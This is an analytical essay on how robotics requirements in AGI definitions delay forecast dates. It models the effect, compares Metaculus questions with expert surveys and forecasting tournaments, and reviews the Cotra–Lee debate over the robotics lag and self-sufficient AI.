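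Robots are further from meeting the competent-cook question, which requires them to cook many dishes in unfamiliar kitchens and fail at most 1% of the time. Better control alone would not be enough, since a robot that completed 90% of its recipes would still fail ten times too often. Robots are further still from doing most manual jobs. They are not yet reliable enough for repetitive work outside warehouses and laundries, while care work, roofing and repairs also require better hands, and bodies that can safely lift a person or balance on a slope.

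## How a physical requirement moves a forecast date

How long a physical requirement delays AGI depends on both how soon AI meets the mental requirements and how quickly robots improve. If robots can already make coffee in unfamiliar kitchens when an AI can first do every desk job, the coffee test adds no delay. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that different definitions of AGI lead to different forecasts. Elementary probability helps estimate how much those forecasts should differ.

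### The later of two dates

Let *C* be the date when AI first meets a definition's cognitive conditions, and *R* the date when it first meets the physical one. The definition requires both, so AI meets it on the later of the two dates:

*T* = max(*C*, *R*)

If *C* is 2028 and *R* is 2031, then *T* is 2031 and the physical requirement adds three years. If *R* is instead 2027, *T* is 2028 and the requirement adds nothing. The delay is therefore max(0, *R* − *C*), which is zero unless the robotics date is later.

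Forecasters know neither date, so they have to work with probabilities. AI can have met the whole definition by a date *t* only if it has met both parts by then:

P(*T* ≤ *t*) ≤ P(*C* ≤ *t*) and P(*T* ≤ *t*) ≤ P(*R* ≤ *t*)

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 75% chance of meeting the cognitive conditions by the end of 2030 and a 50% chance of meeting the physical one. The chance of both is then at most 50%. The exact figure depends on how the two dates are related:

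| Relation between the dates | Chance that AI meets both by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Robots never come first | 50% |
| The dates are independent | 37.5% |
| The two successes coincide as rarely as possible | 25% |

If robots never come first, AI has also met the cognitive conditions in every future that has a capable robot by 2030, so the full 50% counts. If the dates are independent, the forecaster multiplies the two chances:

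0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375

The 25% figure would require robots to succeed in every future in which the cognitive side fails. That could happen if companies had to neglect one to advance the other.

The true figure probably lies between 37.5% and 50%, because many events would affect both dates. By early December 2026, the factors users had listed under Metaculus' main AGI question included a collapse in funding for AI companies, export controls on memory chips and a Chinese war with Taiwan. Any of these could slow progress on both robots and chatbots. General-purpose language models can now control robots, so some advances in thinking also improve movement. A forecaster who multiplies the two chances will therefore tend to predict AGI too late.

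A rule that one system must do everything can instead make the date later. The first AI to meet the cognitive conditions and the first to build a model car may be different systems, and somebody would then have to combine their abilities in one system. Under such a rule, max(*C*, *R*) is the earliest possible date.

The median of *T*, the date by which both conditions are met, cannot be earlier than the later of the two conditions' medians. Before that later median, one condition has less than a 50% chance of having been met, so the chance that both have been met is also below 50%.

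When a definition of AGI has two conditions, the median date for meeting both can be later than the median for either one. If the conditions are independent and equally hard, so that each has the same chance *p* of being met by any given date, the chance that AI has met both is *p*², which reaches 50% only when *p* is about 71%. As of late October 2026, the Metaculus forecast for "weakly general" AI reached 50% in September 2027 and 75% in November 2029. A straight line between those points reaches 71% in June 2029. Adding an independent, equally hard condition would therefore delay the median by about 21 months, even though the new condition would be met last only half the time.

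### Why a gap between medians is not a typical delay

The obvious way to measure the effect of a physical requirement is to subtract the median without it from the median with it. That gives the distance between two medians, which can differ greatly from the delay a forecaster expects. Suppose there are three equally likely futures:

| Future | Cognitive conditions met | Whole definition met | Delay |
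|---|---|---|---|
| Robots stall | 2027 | 2033 | 6 years |
| Both advance quickly | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| Both advance slowly | 2034 | 2035 | 1 year |

The median date for meeting the cognitive conditions is 2028, and the median date for meeting the whole definition is 2033. These medians are five years apart, but the median delay is one year, because each delay is measured within a single future and the two median dates come from different futures.

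Averages don't have this problem. In the example, the average dates are two years and eight months apart, which is also the average delay. But averages are of little use for AGI forecasts because forecasters put some probability on extremely distant dates. In early 2025, they put 1.7% on dates after 2199. Even if all of that fell in the year 2200, it would add about three years to the average.

### The two Metaculus questions in October 2026

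On 26 October 2026, the Metaculus medians for Anthony's weak question, which doesn't require a robot, and Barnett's question on general AI, which does, were about three years and two months apart. The gap was 18 months at the lower quartile and almost seven years at the upper quartile. The choice of question could therefore move the date much further for forecasters who expect slow progress, so they have much more reason to read the criteria.

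The quartiles also give a rough estimate of how often general AI would follow weakly general AI by a particular date. On 1 November 2029 the weak question reaches 75%. Barnett's question reaches 25% on 26 March 2028 and 50% on 8 November 2030, which are 957 days apart, and 1 November 2029 falls 585 days into that period. If the probability rises steadily, it has reached

25% + (585 / 957) × 25% ≈ 40%

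If the weak conditions always come first, the forecast implies that AI has also met the general ones in about 54% of the futures in which it has met the weak ones by November 2029:

0.40 / 0.75 ≈ 0.54

In the other 46%, a weakly general AI exists but no system yet meets Barnett's conditions. The same calculation for 26 March 2028 gives 44% instead of 54%, so the second milestone catches up only slowly.

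The result depends somewhat on the assumption of a steady rise. Whatever the shape of the curve, the probability for Barnett's question on 1 November 2029 must be between 25% and 50%, so the result must be between a third and two-thirds. The result also depends on the order of the milestones, because a system might build the car and pass the other general tests before anyone has run the Atari test in the weak question. If that happens in some futures, 54% is an upper limit.

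By 6 December the median for general AI had moved to 15 April 2030. The gap would have shrunk to about two years and seven months if the weak median had stayed where it was in October, but would not have changed if the weak median had moved by the same amount. A move in one median alone therefore doesn't show whether forecasters had become more optimistic about robots.

### How the gap has changed

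The two medians have moved a long way since early 2025, and not in step:

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | About December 2026 | 4 April 2030 | 3.3 |
| 13 October 2025 | 15 August 2027 | October 2033 | 6.2 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | 4.6 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3.2 |

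The first row is approximate because the median for Anthony's question ranged from October 2026 to February 2027 around that time. The gap was 5.2 years in February 2026. It changed by half a year within October 2025, so small movements are not very informative.

The gap between the weak and general Metaculus medians could have fallen from 6.2 years to 3.2 without any good news about robots. On 13 October 2025, the weak median was 1.8 years away and the general median was 8.0 years away. A year later, they were about 0.85 and 4.0 years away. Both waits had roughly halved, so the gap between them had too. Forecasters would have produced the same change if they had expected all AI progress to go twice as fast, without deciding that robots were catching up with software. The two waits did not shrink evenly during the year, though. In June 2026, the general median was only 3.3 times as far away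 as the weak one, compared with more than four times in both Octobers.

The widening in 2025 is harder to explain. The weak median moved back by well under a year, while the general one moved back by three and a half. Some delay is normal when time passes and nothing happens, because forecasters have to move the probability they had placed on dates that are now in the past. Suppose that in early 2025 they gave general AI a 10% chance of arriving by October. If it doesn't arrive, and they learn nothing else, the new median is the date at which the old forecast had reached

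0.10 + 0.90 / 2 = 0.55

Metaculus's early 2025 forecast had a median of April 2030 and an upper quartile of April 2038. The 55% point is a fifth of the way from the median to the upper quartile, so the median would move about 19 months later even without any bad news.

The weak question's median should have moved later too. One of its forecasts from the same winter had a lower quartile of 20 November 2025, a median of 7 February 2027 and an upper quartile of 4 December 2029. Nearly a quarter of the probability was on dates that had passed by mid-October, and ruling those out would delay the median by about 15 months. It moved by six months, and Anthony's question still had a median of April 2027 in September. News during 2025 seems to have offset much of the expected delay on the weak question but not on the general one, as one would expect if software advanced and robots did not. It could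 also mean that forecasters had started to take the two-hour Turing test more seriously, or that different people were updating their forecasts.

Earlier changes were larger. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, written soon after the release of GPT-4, gives medians of January 2026 and October 2031. A year before, the medians were October 2042 and mid-2057, almost 15 years apart. The title of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, from March 2023, implies a gap of about eight years.

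The general median moved more than 25 years earlier within about a year, mostly because of language models that could not handle physical objects. If forecasters had thought that robotics would be the last condition met, and that it advanced independently of language models, GPT-4 should have moved the median very little. Either they expected better language models to lead to better robots, or they had expected another condition to be met last.

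### Asking about the interval directly

Metaculus also asks forecasters for the interval directly, which avoids subtracting medians. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked for the number of months until the first "superintelligent" AI. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* compares the answers with those to the two main questions, whose medians were then 57 months apart. The median answer to the direct question was 25.8 months. The post reports that the direct question used Barnett's definition of strong AI, despite the word "superintelligent", but its writer was unsure which definition of weak AGI applied.

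One commenter pointed out that medians can produce such a difference even if the same people answered all three questions and each was consistent. Other readers suggested that different people had answered each question, or that some had forgotten to update their forecasts.

Later figures make it unlikely that the mathematics is the whole explanation:

| When | Gap between the two medians | Median answer to the direct question |
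|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 68 to 74 months | 32.6 months |
| October 2026 | 38 months | 28.1 months |

The gap between the medians fell by about half, while the answer to the direct question about the interval fell by less than five months. In October 2026 the direct question had 357 forecasters and Barnett's had about 1,900, so most of the people who contributed to the main forecast had never answered the direct question.

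In principle, the direct question is the better measure of a delay, because forecasters answering it have to imagine one future and count the months within it. Their answers in October 2026 were widely spread, with a 25% chance that the interval would be shorter than about 8 months and a 25% chance that it would be longer than about 117 months, or almost ten years. This spread fits the max(*C*, *R*) model, in which the delay is short or zero in some futures and very long in those where robots stall, but it also fits disagreement about what counts as superintelligent.

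On another question, forecasters estimated how many years will pass between the "silver" Turing test, one of the four weak conditions, and AGI. Their median answer in October 2025 was 1.3 years. This gap should be longer than the gap between weakly general AI and AGI, because AI must pass that test and meet three other conditions to count as weakly general. But 1.3 years is less than half of casens' 32.6 months. Only 41 people had answered, and the question may not use Barnett's definition of AGI, so the result mainly shows the risk of relying on questions with few forecasters.

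### How much of the gap is due to the robot

Only part of the gap is due to the robot, since the two main questions also differ in other ways. The largest other difference is probably Barnett's harder Turing test. Metaculus has a separate question about a similar test, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), and its median in October 2025 was 10 May 2029. That was more than a year and a half after the weak median and about four years before the general one, which was in mid-to-late 2033. On these figures, the harder Turing test accounts for a little over a quarter of the gap. The remaining four years or so come from the car-assembly task and anything else that delays the general question, such as the programming benchmark and the rule that one system must do everything.

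Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) lists the separate Turing test question with an upper quartile of October 2033. In mid-October 2025, that was also the median date for general AI. Forecasters therefore gave AI a 75% chance of passing the Turing test by October 2033 and a 50% chance of meeting the whole set of conditions by then. If both questions use the same Turing test, these forecasts imply a 25% chance that AI will have passed it by that date but not yet meet all the other conditions.

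The model also limits what forecasters could have believed about the remaining conditions, including the car. Their chance of being met by October 2033 had to be at least 50%, because the whole set cannot be more likely than one of its parts. It also had to be at most 75%, because something other than the Turing test is missing in a quarter of all futures. If the two were independent, the chance would be 67%:

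0.50 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67

The median date for the remaining conditions was therefore no later than October 2033, and probably a few years earlier. The general AI median is usually too late as a forecast for the robot, because part of the delay comes from waiting for the other conditions to be met.

Estimates based on the Turing test question are unstable, though. In February 2025 its median on Metaculus was 7 February 2029, only 14 months before the general AI median. By October, the gap between the two medians had grown to about four years. The Turing test median had moved by just three months, and the number of forecasters had risen from 171 to 175. Probably few of the earlier forecasters had updated their answers, while many people had changed their forecasts for general AI. Comparing a question that many people update with one that few do can therefore produce a large gap that is unrelated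 to robots.

Discussion on the platform offers little evidence that forecasters were thinking mainly about the car. The dozen top factors listed under the general AI question in early December 2026 included long chains of agent actions, power grid permits and government regulation, but nothing about robots. However, users can account for a condition in their forecasts without writing about it, and a shortage of chips or power would also slow robotics.

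These figures allow a rough estimate of the gap between the two medians in late 2026. If the Turing test median had stayed at May 2029, it would be 18 months before the general AI median as of October 2026. But the forecasters who do update their predictions have roughly halved the expected wait for both main milestones since October 2025. If the Turing test forecast had changed in the same way, its median would be August 2028, about two years and three months before the general AI median.

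Dropping the car requirement from Barnett's question would probably bring its October 2026 median forecast forward by at most about two years, from late 2030 to between mid-2028 and mid-2029. The programming benchmark and the single-system rule would remain, and either could make the date later than it would be for the Turing test alone. If robots keep improving as quickly as they did in autumn 2026, the car requirement might not affect the date at all, but if they stall, removing it could bring the date forward by a decade.

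## What surveys and forecasters say about the robotics lag

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a widely quoted survey of 2,778 researchers, conducted in late 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. The wording of the questions doesn't support reading the gap of almost 70 years as a robotics lag, with capable software arriving in 2047 and robots catching up in 2116.

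### Every task and every occupation

The survey calls the 2047 milestone "high-level machine intelligence" and the 2116 one "full automation of labor". For both, machines must do the work better and more cheaply than people, without human help. The first is defined by tasks and the second by occupations, so both include manual work such as bricklaying. Respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines.

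In all three rounds of the survey, the forecast date for machines to do all occupations was much later than the date for them to do all tasks. The date for occupations should be about the same or earlier, because a machine that can do every task in a bricklayer's day can do the bricklayer's job. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 round, which had 352 respondents.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
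|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) put the two questions to different participants, so nobody had to reconcile the two dates. The questions also had different introductions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the participants asked about occupations first answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

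Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. They suggest that some people may have pictured physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. If so, what respondents pictured affected their answers, even though the definitions treat manual work alike. Another part of the survey makes this unlikely to be the main cause. Respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science, health care, management and the arts. If expectations about manual jobs such as plumbing and roofing had pushed the date to 2116, construction or repair would probably appear among the top five.

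Smaller changes in wording also had large effects. Half the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, while the other half gave the chance of success by given years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. This 17-year gap is many times the delay of up to two years that the model car requirement probably adds to Metaculus' median.

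Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast, with a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also shows that 2116, an average of the respondents' forecasts, is a date few of them would have chosen. He estimated each person's forecast for 2080 and 2100, and found that many thought it almost certain that all occupations would be automated by then, while many others thought it almost impossible.

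### Wiring a house and solving a famous problem

The survey's questions about individual tasks are more useful for estimating the lag, because each describes something specific. About 250 people estimated when each task would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. Counting from 2023, they gave these dates:

| Task | Physical? | 50% chance that it is feasible |
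|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | Yes | By 2033 |
| Build any LEGO set from the instructions with a non-specialized robot | Yes | By 2033 |
| Replicate a good machine-learning paper | No | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | Yes | 2040 |
| Research and write a good machine-learning paper | No | 2042 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | No | 2045 |
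| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | No | 2050 |

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 apparently did not expect physical work to be automated last. They thought a robot would be able to wire a house ten years before AI could solve a famous mathematical problem. They also expected retail salespeople, who stock shelves and fold clothes, to be replaceable sooner than AI researchers, who work almost entirely at a computer. In one version of the questions, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could fully replace salespeople by 2043. For AI researchers, 80,000 Hours reports a median of 10% by the same year.

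Several of the dates for mental tasks have already proved too late. OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 24 years before the survey's date for a problem of that kind. Such a system can presumably also prove publishable theorems, though the survey's version of that task includes thinking up the theorems. More recent forecasts were too late as well. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Navier–Stokes is one of those problems, and the solution came less than a year after the paper.

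AI also learned to program earlier than the surveyed researchers expected. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, and in 2023 they revised this to 2025. 80,000 Hours thinks AI could perhaps already do it in 2023 and certainly could by 2024.

Forecasts for physical tasks, by contrast, have tended to be too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecasts from a 2016 survey with what happened afterwards. Respondents expected robots to fold laundry by mid-2021, but robots still hadn't met that forecast when the magazine checked. By late 2026, robots were reliably folding towels for paying customers, but matching a clothing-store employee would also require folding shirts and trousers quickly. Respondents also expected robots to assemble any LEGO set by 2026. That date looks too early as well, given that GPT-6 Astra often failed to fit a puzzle piece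 into its recess.

If experts expect mental tasks too late and physical tasks too early, the real lag will be longer than their forecasts imply. But laundry and LEGO are only two tasks, and robots improved unusually fast in the autumn of 2026, so a forecaster should not extend this pattern far into the future.

Surveys about housework can also be misleading if they mix tasks that need very different skills. The Star's *Robots could soon be able to take care of these household tasks* (2023) describes a study in which AI experts expected 39% of domestic work to be automated by 2033, averaged over 17 tasks. Most of them expected robots to do tasks such as grocery shopping. But people can order groceries online, so progress on that task is weak evidence that a robot could clean a bathroom.

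### A tournament question without a robot

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 included 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts. One question asked them when "advanced AI" would arrive. According to 80,000 Hours, the question used the same definition that Metaculus uses for general AI, so the forecasts would include robotics.

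The full question, which Rose Hadshar quotes in an account written with the tournament's organizers, doesn't require a robot. Its conditions on conversation, knowledge and programming resemble those in Barnett's Metaculus question. In place of the model car, it requires the system to learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, much like Anthony's question. The Samotsvety team's January 2023 forecast didn't require a robot either. It defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who could get help from experts.

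The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. Both groups were very uncertain; the superforecasters' 90% range was 2035 to 2120. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the forecasters last updated them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

On the same day, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2040. Its users therefore expected a system that could build the car 20 years before the superforecasters expected one that only had to play the game. A physical requirement should make a forecast later, so the two groups must have disagreed about AI progress in general by enough to outweigh any effect of that requirement.

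After the tournament, the organizers asked participants about a broader kind of AGI, in which cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour or transform the economy to a comparable degree. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070 and experts gave it 25%, although both groups had given the four-part definition a 50% chance of being met well before then. Manual work may account for some of the difference. But full substitution also covers every desk job, and far more people answered this survey than the tournament question, so the results can't isolate the effect of robots.

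### Recent forecasts without manual work

A more recent expert forecast explicitly excludes manual work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveyed in April and May 2026. The survey question defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. LEAP has covered robotics in a separate round of questions.

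The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that would happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the futures in which the panel never agrees. To find the date by which the overall chance reaches 50%, one needs the point at which the conditional forecast reaches

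0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%

This is halfway between the 50% point in 2050 and the 75% point in 2065, so the overall median is around 2057. The figure is rough because it combines medians from two separate answers.

Even 2050 is about 20 years later than Metaculus' median forecast for a general AI that can build a model car. LEAP's definition is more demanding in other ways, since it covers every non-physical occupation, and panelists might take years to agree that a system qualifies. The panel has also underestimated software progress. Its experts expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the evaluation group METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos while the survey was still open.

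People who build AI, or study its development most closely, expect it much sooner. 80,000 Hours summarizes the forecasts of AI company leaders as AGI within two to five years, often without a clear definition. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project gives dates for its Automated Coder, which can replace all the human programmers at a leading AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimates that AI already makes coding there twice as fast. He thinks the gain over unaided work, now equal to 1, doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed of about 20 times, or a gain of 19. The wait is then

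log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

His colleague Brendan Halstead is more cautious, giving a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. These forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible, so regulation or a voluntary pause could delay the milestone. An Automated Coder is also a much narrower milestone than LEAP's AGI.

### AI that could survive without people

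A milestone at the other extreme requires nearly all the physical work behind modern technology. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI could keep growing its own population if every person died. AI would have to run mines, factories and power stations, repair its machines and make its own chips. Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks such "self-sufficient AI" is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

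| Forecaster and date | Event | Manual work required? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, October 2022 | Four tests, including an Atari game | No | 50% by 2060 |
| Tournament experts, October 2022 | The same four tests | No | 50% by 2046 |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | Adversarial Turing test | No | 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 |
| AI researchers, late 2023 | Every task | Yes | 50% by 2047 |
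| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Non-physical occupations | No | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus users, December 2026 | Four tests, including a model car | Yes | 50% by April 2030 |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Yes | Over 50% within ten years |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Yes | 50% within 50 years |

Forecasts that require manual work are not consistently later than the others. The Metaculus forecast requires it, yet its date is 20 years earlier than the LEAP date for AI that does desk work. The dates also depend on who answered, when they answered and how hard the rest of the definition was, so comparing dates from different groups can't measure the robotics lag.

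Lee comes closer to estimating the robotics lag directly. He imagines a society in which AI makes all the important decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. He thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. His estimate avoids the problem of subtracting medians because it compares two stages of the same future.

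### Whether capable AI would speed up robotics

Cotra and Lee are fairly close on *C*, the date in the previous chapter's model when AI meets the cognitive conditions, but far apart on *R*, when it meets the physical one. By Cotra's account, Lee had written that he would not be surprised if AI had the mental abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years, but he doubts that it would have enough suitable bodies.

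Cotra thinks that weak control software holds humanoid robots back more than poor bodies do. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, but the robots are not yet very useful. If software is the main problem, better AI could make existing robots useful almost immediately, and the lag would shrink as *C* arrived. She says AI learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time because developers trained it on a very broad range of text. She expects training on a broad range of physical tasks to have a similar effect.

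The robot tests of autumn 2026 support part of this argument. General-purpose language models overtook every system designed for robots in one ranking of robot benchmarks, so improvements in general-purpose models can carry over to movement. But the same models rarely managed to load a dish, so it is unclear how much better thinking alone will improve their performance on physical tasks.

AI could also shorten the lag by doing research. The median respondent to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within 30 years. These estimates are for a machine that can already do every physical task. An AI that could only think would probably speed up progress less, because people would still have to build prototypes and run experiments.

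Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects a faster path from an Automated Coder to more advanced AI than the project's model predicts, mainly because AI would help design and manufacture hardware. Halstead, also a member of the project, thinks accounting for automated hardware research would make it quite unlikely that this path takes more than five years. Both forecasts are about AI progress in general, but an AI that could improve chip production could presumably improve the production of motors and robot hands too.

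The opposing case begins with the shortage of training data for robots. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) argues that how fast robotics advances will depend on high-quality training data and on combining AI models with simulation and an understanding of the physical world. Developers train language models on trillions of tokens, which are small units of text, but robot datasets are much smaller. Robots also need records of touch and motion, which developers can't collect from websites. Simulation can supply more practice, but it leaves out some real-world complexity, and the review notes that engineers have to calibrate it at considerable cost.

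Touch is the hardest of these to record. Lee points out that a human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. The interviewer, Clara Collier, cites roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers may not yet have sensors that can capture the signals behind human dexterity. If he is right, even a brilliant AI would need better sensors before it could learn from such data. Others in the field reply that a robot need not copy the human hand, just as self-driving cars use radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, to make up for their cameras' weaknesses. Cotra also expects AI to need less data as it gets better at reading textbooks, trying things out and learning from its mistakes.

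Manufacturing could cause a longer delay. Lee estimates that getting from a working prototype with human abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots would take 10 to 20 years. He bases this partly on Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that already worked well when he saw them. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still not everywhere, though he doesn't think they needed any major technical breakthrough. Brooks argues that the technologies that reshaped the world economy, such as household electricity and container shipping, each took more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to do so.

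A simple calculation shows how much depends on the growth of production. Suppose that companies make 10,000 capable humanoids in the first year and double their output every year. The total reaches 100 million after about 13 years, because

10,000 × (2^13.3 − 1) ≈ 100 million

If output tripled every year, reaching the target would take about nine years, within Cotra's ten. A smaller target of one million in total would also fit, taking less than seven years if output doubled every year.

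This assumes that the robots never wear out. Lee stresses repairs because a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week is of little use to an employer. If every robot lasted a week and nobody could repair it, keeping 100 million working would take 5.2 billion new ones a year. If production doubled every year, reaching that rate would take about 19 years, six years longer than building 100 million robots that last. More durable robots could therefore shorten the lag by years, even if they were no more intelligent.

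Partial automation may also weaken the incentive to automate the rest of a job. Lee expects companies to use cheap, specialized machines for 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the remainder, such as carrying parts to a robot bolted to the floor. This makes business sense, but it leaves people in essential roles across the economy. Cotra sees strong incentives to automate further in at least one industry, chipmaking. Demand for AI chips already strains TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them, and automating more of the work might allow factories to be built faster. Lee replies that chip factories have probably automated most routine tasks already, and that the shortage may be of experts with knowledge that nobody has written down.

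How much AI can shorten the lag depends on what causes it. Imagine a lag of ten years, six of which go into research and four into building factories. An AI that made research ten times faster but did nothing for construction would reduce it to

6 / 10 + 4 = 4.6 years

Even infinitely fast research would leave a lag of four years. If research accounted for nine of the ten years, the same AI would cut the lag to 1.9 years. People who think robots mainly lack good software will therefore expect a shorter lag after *C* than people who think robots mainly lack durable parts and production lines.

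The length of the lag also depends on the type of physical requirement. One robot is enough to pass the coffee test or build the model car, so slow factory growth would hardly delay either, though poor data and clumsy hands could. A definition that requires machines to be capable of every manual job also requires robots that are reliable and cheap to run, but not necessarily many of them. Self-sufficient AI requires all of this and enough robots to do the work. Lee's figure of 50 years for self-sufficiency is therefore compatible with a robot making coffee in a stranger's kitchen before 2029.

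Evidence from the next few years could change both forecasts. Cotra would expect a later date for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated for two or three years. That hasn't happened so far, as the best systems improved faster on several robot benchmarks in autumn 2026 than in the year before. Lee would expect an earlier date if companies rapidly increased production of humanoids and made them much cheaper and easier to repair, but benchmark scores don't show whether this is happening. Cotra also wants researchers to track how many people AI still depends on, from miners to power station workers, which she guesses is tens of millions.
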